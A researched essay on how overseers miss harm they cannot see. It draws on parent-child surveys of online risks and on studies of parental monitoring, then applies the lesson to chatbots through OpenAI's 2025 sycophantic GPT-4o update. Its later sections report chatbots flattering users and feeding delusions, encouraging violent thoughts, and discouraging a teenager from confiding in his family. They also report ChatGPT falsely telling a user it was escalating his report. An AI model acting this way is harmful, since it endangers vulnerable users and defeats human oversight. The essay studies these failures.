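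| Parents are right whenever they say yes | 19 | 6 | 0 | 24% |
| Parents are sometimes right | 12 | 13 | 7 | 52% |
| Parents' answers are unrelated to the child's | 5 | 20 | 14 | 80% |

The last column is the miss rate. To calculate it, researchers take only the families in which the child says yes and count how many of the parents don't. If the child's answers are accurate, subtracting the miss rate from 100% gives the detection rate for that kind of event. The two measures are related as follows:

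parents who say yes = children who say yes × (1 − miss rate) + parents who say yes when the child says no

Extra reports from some parents can hide many meetings that other parents miss. eSafety's *Mind the Gap* (2022), an earlier Australian survey of about 3,590 parent-child pairs, found that 12% of children aged 8 to 17 had met somebody face to face after first getting to know them online, and that 10% of parents said their child had done so. These totals are close partly because parents of young children reported more meetings than the children did, which offset some of the meetings that parents of teenagers missed. Among 8- to 10-year-olds, 6% of children and 8% of parents reported a meeting, compared with 19% of children and 13% of parents among 14- to 17-year-olds.

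eSafety also concludes that parents tend to be aware when somebody has asked a teenager for sexual images, because 11% of teenagers and 10% of parents reported it. That may be true, but two similar totals can't establish it.

### What parents miss, risk by risk

Miss rates are available for only some risks. The European rates below include parents who said no but not those who answered "don't know", while the Australian rates include every parent who wasn't aware.

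| What the child reported | Survey | Children reporting it | Miss rate among their parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing sexual images online | Livingstone and colleagues | 14% | 40% |
| Receiving nasty or hurtful messages | Livingstone and colleagues | 6% | 56% |
| Receiving sexual messages (ages 11–16) | Livingstone and colleagues | 15% | 52% |
| Meeting an online contact in person | Livingstone and colleagues | 9% | 61% |
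| Hurtful treatment by others online | eSafety | 45% | 49% |
| Treating someone else hurtfully online | eSafety | 26% | 66% |
| Offensive remarks about race, sex, religion or similar | eSafety | 11% | 36% |

Leaving out the "don't know" answers makes the European parents look better informed than they were. Only 6% of them said their child had received sexual messages, while 15% of children said they had. If all those parents were right, 40% of the affected children had a parent who knew and 60% did not. Since 52% of the affected children had a parent who said no, about 8% must have had a parent who was unsure.

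Even though parents miss about half of the cases, most parents who say nothing has happened are right, because most children haven't had the experience. Of 100 European children, 6 had received nasty messages, and the parents of 3 or 4 of those 6 said their child hadn't. Most parents of the other 94 also said no, and they were right. A parent who said no therefore had about a 96% chance of being right. This may be why parents stay so confident. Their confidence is justified in most homes, and in the others, parents see much the same thing from outside their child's room.

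For potentially harmful content, the surveys give only totals. In each pair of figures below, the children's share comes first and the parents' second.

| Content the teenager had seen | New Zealand, ages 13–17 | Australia, ages 14–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Gory or violent images | 36% / 22% | 37% / 24% |
| Hate messages | 27% / 13% | 39% / 21% |
| People's experiences of taking drugs | 26% / 11% | 37% / 17% |
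| Ways of hurting themselves | 20% / 8% | 25% / 12% |
| Ways of killing themselves | 17% / 8% | 20% / 10% |
| Ways to be very thin | 15% / 6% | 28% / 15% |

For most of these, parents reported exposure about half as often as teenagers did. Pacheco and Melhuish conclude that the gap is smaller in New Zealand than in other countries. Their conclusion is reasonable for upsetting experiences in general, where parents reported three quarters as many as children did. For harmful content, New Zealand parents were no more accurate than Australian parents. The Australian gap was wider for sexual material. 47% of teenagers reported receiving a sexual message, while 16% of parents reported that their teenager had received one.

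One of the wider New Zealand gaps between children's and parents' answers is partly due to the different periods they were asked about. Of the children, 38% said they had ever had contact online with someone they had never met, while 26% of parents said their child had done so in the past year. Netsafe's *Parent awareness of children's online lives*, a web summary, also gives 38% and 26% as the figures for meeting people face to face, but the factsheet gives 10% and 6%.

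### Hearing about it, guessing it and forgetting it

Parents get much of their knowledge from their children, but parents who have been told about an incident often don't say so when asked. In the eSafety survey, 69% of the children who had suffered hurtful treatment said they had told their parents, but only 51% of their parents were aware of it. Among children who had treated someone else badly, 65% said they had told their parents and 34% of the parents were aware.

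The regulator suggests that parents forget or dismiss what they hear. Another possible explanation is that only one parent per household took part, and the child may have told the other one. But that should have produced a similar drop for offensive remarks about a child's race, sex or religion, where 63% of the children had told their parents and 64% of the parents were aware. Parents may take such remarks more seriously and so remember them. If so, an overseer can end up unaware of harm even after somebody has reported it.

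Parents can also be right about what their child has seen online without having learned anything about that child. In Europe, 42% of the children who had received hurtful messages told a parent, as did about a quarter of those upset by sexual images. Yet 56% of parents whose child had received hurtful messages said the child had not, compared with 40% of parents whose child had seen sexual images. Many parents presumably assume, from their general view of the internet, that a teenager has seen pornography. They can then be right about their own child without knowing about a particular incident that upset the child.

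How well informed parents feel is a poor guide to how much they know. Burton and colleagues found that 18% of parents of 10- to 12-year-olds agreed that they didn't really know what their child was doing online, rising to 38% for 16- and 17-year-olds. But among children with a social media account, 20% of the younger group had a parent who was unaware of it, compared with 3% of the older group. Parents of young children were also more often unaware that their child had used generative AI. These gaps concern what the child uses, which is easier to find out than what happened there. For hurtful treatment, the earlier eSafety survey found that about half of parents were aware in every age group.

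Parents seem to judge the internet's effects on their child best when they can see them. In the 2026 report, 44% of parents said that being online got in the way of homework and 38% that it reduced their child's sleep, compared with 31% and 29% of children. Parents were also more likely to overestimate than to underestimate how often their child used messaging apps and games. But they underestimated a benefit that is hard to see. Half of the children said the internet helped them emotionally, for instance by making them feel better when they felt bad, but only 35% of parents said so. The questions on homework and sleep had different formats for parents and children, and children have a motive to play down lost sleep. Still, if parents were simply in denial about the internet's harms, one would expect them to overlook the lost sleep and notice the emotional benefit.

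Byrne, Katz and colleagues (2014), in *Peers, Predators, and Porn*, surveyed 456 American parent-child pairs to find out which parents underestimate risky contacts online. Their study comes closest to testing whether parents misjudge risk when a child can go online in private. A child's access to a private computing space helped to predict underestimation, as did a permissive parenting style and difficulty talking about online risks.

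Premise 1 would predict this, but there are other explanations. Children with a private computer may have more risky contacts. If parents always learn of half, they miss one contact out of two but five out of ten, so their count is off by more even though the detection rate is the same. Families who choose to put the computer in the child's bedroom may also differ from other families in ways the survey didn't measure.

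### When the child's answer is wrong

All of these calculations treat the child's answer as true. Some children tick the wrong box or misunderstand the question, and these mistakes distort the results most when the event is rare. If 6% of children have received hurtful messages and 1% of the others say yes by mistake, about 14% of the yes answers are false. When the parents of the children who said yes by mistake correctly say no, the survey counts them as unaware. For something that happens to only 1% of children, the same rate of mistakes would make about half of the yes answers false.

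A likely example comes from the Australian survey in the 2026 report, in which about 8% of the children said they had used wearable haptic technology, meaning suits or gloves that let the wearer feel objects in a virtual world. Such equipment is expensive and uncommon, and some children may have been thinking of a vibrating game controller. The survey counted 28% of these children's parents as unaware, but several of those parents may have known exactly which devices their children had used.

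Children also leave things out. Livingstone and colleagues interviewed them at home and had them fill in the sensitive questions privately, so that neither parents nor interviewers would hear the answers. The later Australian survey began in December 2024, just after parliament had voted to keep under-16s off social media, and Burton and colleagues acknowledge that children may have played down bad experiences there. If a child hides something from both the parent and the researcher, the survey records agreement, so the measured miss rate is too low. Nobody knows whether carelessness or concealment causes the larger error overall, but carelessness probably matters more for rare and odd items, and concealment for shameful ones.

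Sometimes the parent reports a harm and the child doesn't. In New Zealand, 17% of parents and 15% of children said someone had treated the child hurtfully online. In the 2021 Australian survey, 80% of parents said their child had told them in the past year about something upsetting online, while 63% of children said anything had upset them. Parents may be imagining trouble, remembering an incident from two years ago, or describing as upsetting something the child shrugged off. They might also be right, and the child has forgotten or would rather not say.

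Most of the questions are about exposure to a risk rather than harm. About one in three of the European children who had seen sexual images were bothered by them, and one in nine of those who met an online contact in person were bothered by the meeting. A parent who doesn't know about an image the child scrolled past has missed very little. But more than half of the children who received hurtful messages were fairly or very upset. Miss rates for the upsetting cases alone would be more useful, and they might well be lower, because an upset child is easier to notice.

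The samples vary in quality. The European survey sampled families at random, but it dates from 2010, when only a third of the children went online with a phone or other handheld device. By the 2026 survey, 87% used a phone to go online every day. The New Zealand survey recruited from online panels and used quotas and weights to match the population. Byrne's study didn't use a random sample. Parents also had to consent to their children taking part. Those uneasy about a stranger asking their child about sex may have declined, and their children may be the ones who tell their parents least.

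### The same families in the park

The most serious limitation for premise 1 is that these surveys measure how much parents miss online but not how much they miss elsewhere. Few studies have measured both in the same families. Livingstone and colleagues asked children about bullying in every setting, and more had been bullied face to face (13%) than on the internet (6%). But they compared parents' answers with children's only for internet bullying, so their study doesn't show how often parents missed face-to-face bullying.

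Without that number, the 56% miss rate online doesn't show how much moving bullying online affects detection. If parents also miss 56% of bullying in the park, the move has not changed detection, and premise 1 is false for bullying. If they miss 45% in the park, their detection rate falls from 55% to 44% when the bullying moves online, and they will hear of a fifth fewer cases even if the amount of bullying stays the same. If they miss only 20% in the park, the rate falls from 80% to 44%, and they will hear of just over half as many cases as before. Researchers who already interview both parent and child could find out by asking each one more question, about the last time somebody was cruel to the child in person.

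## How parents come to know what they cannot see

Roughly half of parents in the matched surveys had missed something their child reported, which raises the question of how the other half found out. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, recall television advertisements in which parents commented on scenes of teenagers smoking: "My kid doesn't smoke. How do I know? I ask!" If parents learn things by asking, a parent who loses sight of an activity can compensate by asking and checking more. But if most of what parents know is what their children choose to tell them, extra effort may achieve little, and the wrong kind may leave them knowing less.

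### What the questionnaires measured

Psychologists define parental monitoring as keeping track of where a child is, what the child is doing and with whom. By the late 1990s many studies had found that well-monitored adolescents got into less trouble, and researchers advised parents to track their children more carefully. But most of these studies had measured parents' knowledge rather than their tracking, by asking how much parents "REALLY know" about things like where their child goes at night. A mother who finds out by calling other parents gets the same high score as one whose son tells her without being asked.

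Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, pointed out that the earlier studies had linked good behaviour to what parents knew, and that nobody had checked how they knew it. They separated three possible sources, each with its own set of questions:

- *Asking*, which psychologists call solicitation. One question is how often parents start a conversation about the child's day at school.
- *Control*, meaning rules that oblige the child to inform the parents or get permission. One question is whether the child needs permission to stay out late on a weekday evening.
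- *Disclosure*, meaning what the child tells the parents. One question is whether the child, after a night out, wants to tell them about it.

Asking and control are forms of monitoring, and Liu, Chen and Brown (2020) call such strategies parent-driven and disclosure child-driven.

Stattin and Kerr put these questions to 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and to their parents. Parents' knowledge came mainly from their children's disclosure, which was also the source most closely linked to less rule-breaking and less contact with the police. The result held for boys and girls and for children with and without behaviour problems, whether the researchers used the children's answers or the parents'.

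The same two psychologists published a second study that year, *What Parents Know, How They Know It, and Several Forms of Adolescent Adjustment*, with 1,186 fourteen-year-olds. Children's disclosure again explained more of the link between parents' knowledge and the children's adjustment than parents' surveillance did. Feeling controlled was associated with worse adjustment, and parental control was associated with better adjustment only after the researchers accounted for how controlled the children felt.

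### How much more disclosure explains

*Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior* (Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2006) used the Swedish questions on disclosure and knowledge with 690 Belgian students aged 15 to 21 and many of their parents. Its own measure of control combined parents' efforts to find things out with how clearly they stated their expectations. The table shows how strongly each correlated with parental knowledge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

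| Who answered | Disclosure and knowledge | Control and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Students, about their mothers | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Mothers | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Students, about their fathers | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Fathers | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. In the students' answers about their mothers, knowledge shares 38% of its variation with disclosure and 8% with control. In the fathers' answers, the shares are 27% and 20%, a much smaller difference. Perhaps teenagers give more credit to their own openness, and fathers to their own efforts.

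The wording of the questions may also inflate the correlation with disclosure. A student who agrees with "I spontaneously tell my parents about my friends" is likely to agree that the parents know what the student does in free time, since the two statements are nearly the same. The overlap is only partial, though, as a statistical test by Soenens and colleagues showed that the two sets of questions measure distinct things. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall add that Stattin and Kerr were wrong to call their measure voluntary disclosure, since only one question concerned willingness to tell. A child may well report on an evening out because a parent asked or a rule required it, in which case the parent's monitoring partly explains what the parent knows.

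Another difficulty is that these studies measure how much parents seem to know. *Introduction*, by Guilamo-Ramos, Jaccard and Dittus, describes a 2004 workshop at which experts largely agreed that monitoring differs from perceived knowledge, and that researchers typically measure perceived knowledge. On average, the Belgian mothers rated their own knowledge at 4.42 out of 5, while the students rated it at 4.15. Fathers rated their own at 4.07, while the students rated it at 3.69. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* similarly notes that parents often overestimate both what they know and how much their children tell them.

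The detection rate concerns whether parents know of particular harms, such as a harmful message sent to their daughter. None of these questionnaires measured that. Their results make it likely that parents depend on disclosure to learn of such harms too, since few other people could tell them. But parents can feel well informed when their child talks about everything except the message.

### Do children in trouble just say less?

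Later studies mostly confirmed that parents' knowledge depends on what adolescents tell them. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe research in the United States, Chile and the Philippines in which parents knew what their adolescents revealed, while parents who tried to monitor did not always learn more. Some Chilean adolescents told their parents virtually everything even though nobody had actively monitored them. In *Structural relations between sources of parental knowledge feelings of being overly controlled*, a study of early adolescents, adolescents' disclosure and parents' control both contributed to parents' knowledge, but parents' questions did not.

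The link between knowledge and good behaviour is more open to doubt. Delinquent children have the most to hide, so they may tell their parents the least, which would make parents' ignorance a result of delinquency rather than a cause. Lahey, Van Hulle and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Is Parental Knowledge of their Adolescent Offspring's Whereabouts and Peer Associations Spuriously*, using the children of a nationally representative sample of American women. They compared what parents knew about a child's friends at 12 to 13, and again at 14 to 15, with the child's delinquency at 16 to 17. Children whose parents had known more were less likely to end up in the most delinquent group, even after allowing for how delinquent they already were at the earlier age.

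Parents' knowledge predicted later delinquency even after the researchers accounted for earlier delinquency, which it should not have done if it merely reflected how much a child had to hide. Lahey and colleagues conclude only that the association is not solely spurious, and this caution is warranted. A 14-year-old who has broken no laws but has begun to spend time with people who do may already be saying less at home. Low knowledge would then predict later delinquency without causing it. Personality could have a similar effect, and in one ethnically mixed American sample, adolescents' personalities largely accounted for the link between parental knowledge and delinquency.

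Even if the objection is entirely right, it is troubling for an overseer trying to estimate harm. If the children in the most trouble tell their parents the least, parents will detect the smallest share of trouble in the families that have the most of it.

### Whether parents can get a child to talk

Soenens and colleagues argued that parents influence how much a child tells them. In their Belgian data, students told more to parents who were warm and responsive (correlations of 0.51 to 0.64) and less to parents who used *psychological control*, meaning guilt, shaming or the withdrawal of affection (−0.30 to −0.44). They also told slightly more to parents who set clear expectations and actively monitored them (0.18 to 0.31). Each of these three aspects of parenting predicted disclosure independently of the others.

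However, the researchers asked everyone only once. A teenager who talks is easier to be warm to, so the influence could run from child to parent. In *Bortom föräldraskap*, Kerr (2005) reports on a five-year project that followed adolescents aged 10 to 18 and their parents in a Swedish municipality. Much of the influence did seem to run from child to parent. When adolescents behaved badly at home, their parents tended to monitor them less and withdraw emotionally. More monitoring did not predict less delinquency later, but parents' angry outbursts and coldness predicted more.

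Kerr's project also looked at parents whose young teenagers had been drinking. Parents said they would take active steps to stop it, but they tended to change their minds about drinking and see it as less of a problem than before. These parents made the error in premise 2 in a different way. They had detected the harm and then judged it less serious, so a higher detection rate would not have corrected them.

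Most of this research compares families with one another, which can mislead if families with many rules differ in other ways from families with few. Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, compared each family with itself. They surveyed 1,515 Swedish adolescents three times between the ages of about 13 and 16 and examined what happened the year after a family had more rules, questions or disclosure than usual for that family. More rules than usual predicted less delinquency, contrary to Kerr's finding. Asking and disclosure predicted each other, as did disclosure and delinquency.

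This design accounts for lasting differences between families, but not for changes that affect both parent and child, such as a divorce or a new group of friends. The study also relied entirely on the adolescents' own answers. Average delinquency at the start was slightly above "never". A third of the sample had dropped out by the last survey, and those who left had disclosed a little less and offended a little more than those who stayed.

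*A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control as Predictors* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries, including Italy, Kenya, Thailand and the United States, at ages 13, 15 and 16. Adolescents who reported more psychological control by their parents later felt more overcontrolled, and those who felt overcontrolled went on to disclose less. Neither parents' questions nor their rules predicted how much adolescents disclosed. But the disclosure scale includes items about keeping secrets, and when the researchers left those out, parents' questions did predict more disclosure.

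So a parent who asks more may hear more about the child's day while the child keeps just as many secrets. If so, asking would do little to help parents detect serious harm, which is more likely to be among the secrets. Selçuk and colleagues did not test this interpretation directly.

Some adolescents would like more monitoring. In *Do Parents Meet Adolescents' Monitoring Standards?*, 519 Americans aged 12 to 17 compared their parents with a "good parent". Depending on the area of life, such as money, health or phone use, between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more. These adolescents also disclosed less and took more risks than those who wanted no change. Parents who take the research on disclosure as a reason to stop asking could therefore be making a mistake, since some silent children may think nobody is interested.

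### Monitoring that prevents harm without revealing it

The focus on knowledge may also have led researchers to underrate monitoring. In *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025) accept that most of what parents know comes from disclosure, but dispute the assumption that monitoring can help a child only by informing the parent. In their example, a parent who turns on location tracking but never opens the app learns nothing, yet a teenager who knows the parent could look may stay away from certain places.

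Such monitoring would lower the harm rate without raising the detection rate, so an overseer who judged it by how much it revealed would conclude it was useless.

Aks and colleagues found three studies that tested how much of the link between parental monitoring and adolescents' behaviour runs through parents' knowledge. They put the share at 6% to 34%, with the rest running through other routes. That range comes from only five figures in two of the studies, which had 206 and 780 young people. Three of the five figures concern parents' general involvement, and the route through knowledge was not statistically significant for any of those three.

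The range also leaves out cases where the estimates for the two routes have opposite signs, because a percentage would be meaningless. In the largest of the three studies, by Fletcher and colleagues, American high-school students used more drugs and alcohol if their parents monitored them more, once the analysis held parental knowledge constant. Parents probably monitor more when they already suspect something. The case for other routes is plausible, but these figures don't show how much harm monitoring prevents.

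### Software on the phone

Parents can now get information without asking the child for it. *Parental Monitoring in the Digital Age* (2024) lists surveillance, control and asking as ways parents try to keep track of what adolescents do on their devices. Monitoring apps can alert a parent to certain messages or searches. In principle, these alerts could make up for the loss of detection described in premise 1.

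Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026), in *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, surveyed 525 Dutch pairs of parents and adolescents in 2024. Nearly all the parents (99.6%) digitally tracked at least one of school performance, location and finances. Most adolescents accepted this, though they were less accepting of location tracking. Parents who tracked more tended to be more overprotective, but a single survey can't show whether tracking causes overprotectiveness or results from it.

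A child's marks, location and spending would not reveal a stranger asking for photographs. Software that reads messages might, but there is less evidence about it. *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts* describes parents who had received a warning from a monitoring app that their child might be at risk of suicide. About a quarter said the warning had damaged their child's trust in them. The paper suggests that the damage may be worse when nobody has properly told the child what the app monitors and reports. It also points out that children typically have to speak up to get mental health care, so an alert that damages trust could make the next crisis harder to detect.

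That figure comes from the parents, who may overestimate or underestimate their child's trust, and about three quarters of them reported no such damage. A parent might reasonably accept some loss of trust to learn that a child is suicidal. The study did not measure whether the children told their parents less afterwards. Controlled or longitudinal studies of how parental-control software affects risk, trust and concealment are hard to find, and the paper calls for more research. Testers have separately examined how reliably ChatGPT's parental alerts arrive when they should.

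Without such studies, one can at least work out what would have to happen for surveillance to backfire. A parent learns of a harm either because the child tells them or because they find out some other way:

detection rate = share told + (1 − share told) × share of the rest that the parent finds

Suppose a child would tell a parent about 40% of harms, and the parent finds 10% of the rest. Software that reads the child's messages would raise that 10% to 30%.

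| | Share told | Share of the rest found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 40% | 10% | 46% |
| Software, and the child still talks | 40% | 30% | 58% |
| Software, and the child tells half as much | 20% | 30% | 44% |

With these invented figures, the software leaves the parent worse informed only if the share of harms the child reports drops below about 23%. If detection is all that matters, the software would therefore still be worth having after a modest loss of trust. If the child had reported only 5% of harms before, the software would improve detection even if the child then stopped reporting any. The software is most likely to reduce detection in families where the child talks freely, and those parents probably have the least reason to install it.

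A child who knows about the software can also borrow a friend's phone or open a second account, which would push the 30% back down. A parent who judges the software by its alerts would have trouble noticing this hidden activity, or the conversations that the child decided not to start.

Harsher surveillance may therefore lower the detection rate, but this is unproven. The best support is the finding by Selçuk and colleagues that adolescents who feel overcontrolled later disclose less. But they studied guilt and manipulation, not software, and many of the Dutch adolescents evidently did not mind tracking. Even among families with message-reading apps, a correlation between surveillance and secrecy would not show that surveillance causes secrecy, because parents may install the software after a child has gone quiet. To test this, researchers would have to offer the software to families at random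 and ask the children privately, before and after, what had happened to them and whom they had told.

### What a quiet child means

If parents depend on disclosure, silence can mean that nothing has happened or that the child has stopped telling them. Some of this silence is part of growing up. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, a meta-analysis of 31 longitudinal studies, found that disclosure falls with age by 0.15 standard deviations and secrecy rises by 0.19. The drop in disclosure is small. If disclosure follows a bell curve, the average adolescent at the end of a study told parents about as much as someone at the 44th percentile had at the start. Parental control fell more, by 0.40 standard deviations, and parents' knowledge fell by 0.25.

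Adolescents also have ordinary reasons for saying little. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe some who left out details they thought unnecessary, for example when they were going to a known place with friends and had agreed when to be back. Others withheld information to avoid unwanted control, or said they would tell only if a parent asked.

How much parents can learn from a child's silence depends on how much more common silence is among children in trouble than among other children. Suppose that 10 of 100 fourteen-year-olds are in serious trouble, and that 6 of those 10 have gone quiet, along with 27 of the other 90. Of the 33 quiet children, 6 (18%) are in trouble, compared with 4 (6%) of the 67 who still talk. The quiet children are three times as likely to be in trouble, but more than four in five of them are fine. If the number of untroubled children who have gone quiet rises to 54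 by age 16, the risk is 10% in both groups, and parents can no longer use silence to judge whether a child is in trouble.

Nobody has good figures to replace these. The longitudinal studies mostly concern delinquency, where the child has done something wrong and expects punishment. A child being blackmailed by a stranger has done little or nothing wrong, but may be ashamed or afraid of losing the phone. Studies of shoplifters don't show whether such a child would talk more or less readily than they do.

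## How harm in one-to-one AI conversations went unseen

Young people tell chatbots some things they don't tell their parents. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. The research organisation RAND ran the survey in November 2025, and *JAMA Pediatrics* published it the following June. It found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. That is about 12% of the age group, or 5.2 million people.

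Exposure is also rising quickly. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the share was 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. The new share, nearly 1 in 5, is about the same as the share who received professional counselling (19.8%).

The 63.3% comes from about 190 users, so it could be off by around 7 points either way. It also counts users who kept quiet about using a chatbot, whether or not they were harmed. A 16-year-old who asks how to calm down before an exam has little to report. Without a matching figure for people who look up the same worry on a website, it is hard to say whether chatbots make anyone more secretive. Some of these users also have an adult who could ask about it, since people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to use a chatbot for advice.

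### Why a conversation is harder to oversee than a post

If someone posts on a public forum that they have stopped taking their medication because they have special powers, strangers may argue with them, a moderator may step in, and a cousin may see the post and call. In a chatbot conversation, nobody else is present to respond in these ways.

A public post is also the same for everyone who reads it, so one complaint can deal with it for all of them. A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, so the company learns about only one reply from a complaint, and other users may be getting worse ones. Testers have the same problem before release, because they can't try every conversation that people will have.

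The harm may also build up over many messages. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that a user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, which then strengthen the beliefs. They had two copies of an OpenAI model talk to each other for ten turns, one playing a user with some degree of paranoia and the other a chatbot with one of six personalities. Across 300 such conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. The experiment shows how the model adapts, but not how a human would. Still, it suggests why a filter that looks for plainly dangerous messages could miss the early stages, when each reply goes only slightly further than the one before. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes harms that involve no unsafe message, such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people.

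Real conversations can be far longer than ten turns. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families did. The chats contained 391,562 messages, an average of over 20,000 per person. That was too many to label by hand, so the researchers used an AI model and checked 560 of the messages themselves. Agreement between the model and the researchers was only moderate, about the same as agreement among the researchers. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of *sycophancy*, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. The study covered only cases of reported harm, so these percentages don't describe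 ordinary use.

Users may value what is harming them. In the logs, conversations tended to last much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or affection. A user who believes a chatbot has revealed the secrets of the universe has no reason to complain about it. Users do not notice other faults. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has described using AI judges to review conversations, and some of the misbehaviour the judges found seemed imperceptible to the people it affected.

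Yet chatbot conversations leave a nearly perfect record with the provider, whose staff or contractors may read parts of it. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents that show people reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them very personal, to improve the models.

Families can sometimes read the conversations too, but often late. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. After they took her phone away, they found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. Some of the chatbot's replies suggested she had supernatural powers.

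### What OpenAI noticed in 2025

The best account of an AI company missing this kind of harm is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into the emails.

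These messages were reports of a kind, but they didn't look like reports of harm because the senders were delighted. OpenAI had an investigations team that searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but nobody was searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore relied almost entirely on whoever happened to write in to detect those harms.

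In April OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used by default. It tested several versions on small groups of users, who clearly preferred the answers from one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April.

Users complained immediately. In one widely mocked exchange, a user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH.

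OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. So hundreds of millions of people went back to a model that was less flattering than HH but still too flattering. OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default until August.

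The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and killed himself in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and eventually gave him practical help with his plan. A chatbot that talks a teenager out of confiding in anyone adds to the danger and makes the parents less likely to notice it. Arizona has since alleged in court that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged minors from confiding in others, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026).

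Users could easily show HH's flattery to other people by posting a silly answer for strangers to laugh at, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. OpenAI took about five months, from the March emails to the August release, to respond to the distress in private conversations with a new default model. Both problems came from the same tendency in the same product, so this difference is roughly what one would expect if visibility drives correction. The comparison is imperfect because HH was the more extreme version and OpenAI lost little by withdrawing it, whereas withdrawing GG would have made ChatGPT worse at coding.

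### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, confirms most of the story about HH. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Before launch, the automated tests looked good and the trial users liked the model, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the trial users, a decision it later called wrong. Its launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

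The two accounts differ on how clearly anyone had identified the problem. OpenAI states that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

They also leave different impressions of the replacement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the withdrawal, describes the restored version as having "more balanced behavior". It was more balanced than HH, but a reader would not have learned from either statement that it had the same fault in a milder form.

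OpenAI also wrote that users had begun bringing very personal problems to ChatGPT, which it "didn’t see as much even a year ago". This could mean that such use was rarer in 2024 or that OpenAI noticed less of it. Both are probably true, but without an earlier count nobody can say how much each contributed to the change.

The trial itself shows how a harm can look like a success. Take 1,000 test users who each send 10 messages a day. Suppose a new version changes nothing for 990 of them but draws the other 10 into delusions, so that they send 200 messages a day:

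average before: 10 messages a day

average after: (990 × 10 + 10 × 200) ÷ 1,000 = 11.9 messages a day

Use has gone up by 19%, entirely because of the people who came to harm. The hidden harm would therefore make the overseer's figures look better, whereas in the cases covered so far it was only missing from them.

However, if the company counts the share of people who return each day, those 10 users can add at most one percentage point. OpenAI's product team closely watched daily and weekly return rates, so people in crisis probably contributed little to HH's good results. Most of the improvement must have come from ordinary users who liked being flattered.

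### Not seeing, not looking and not acting

Some of the evidence fits a simple explanation, that OpenAI thought ChatGPT was safer than it was because the conversations were private and few reports came in. OpenAI did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were, and it had not studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until 2024. A researcher on that first study described it as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

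Only users and OpenAI could see their conversations with ChatGPT. The company was already searching them for fraud, so it could also have searched them for distress, as it did later in 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A search might have found conversations like Allan Brooks's. Over nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later went through the transcripts, which are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in them. This shows that software could pick up the warning signs in Brooks's case, but not how well it would have worked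 across millions of users, because a tool that flags one known disaster may also flag many harmless chats.

Brooks also tried to report what had happened. ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, and it made such claims repeatedly (Fortune, 2025). A user who believes that a report has gone through may not send another.

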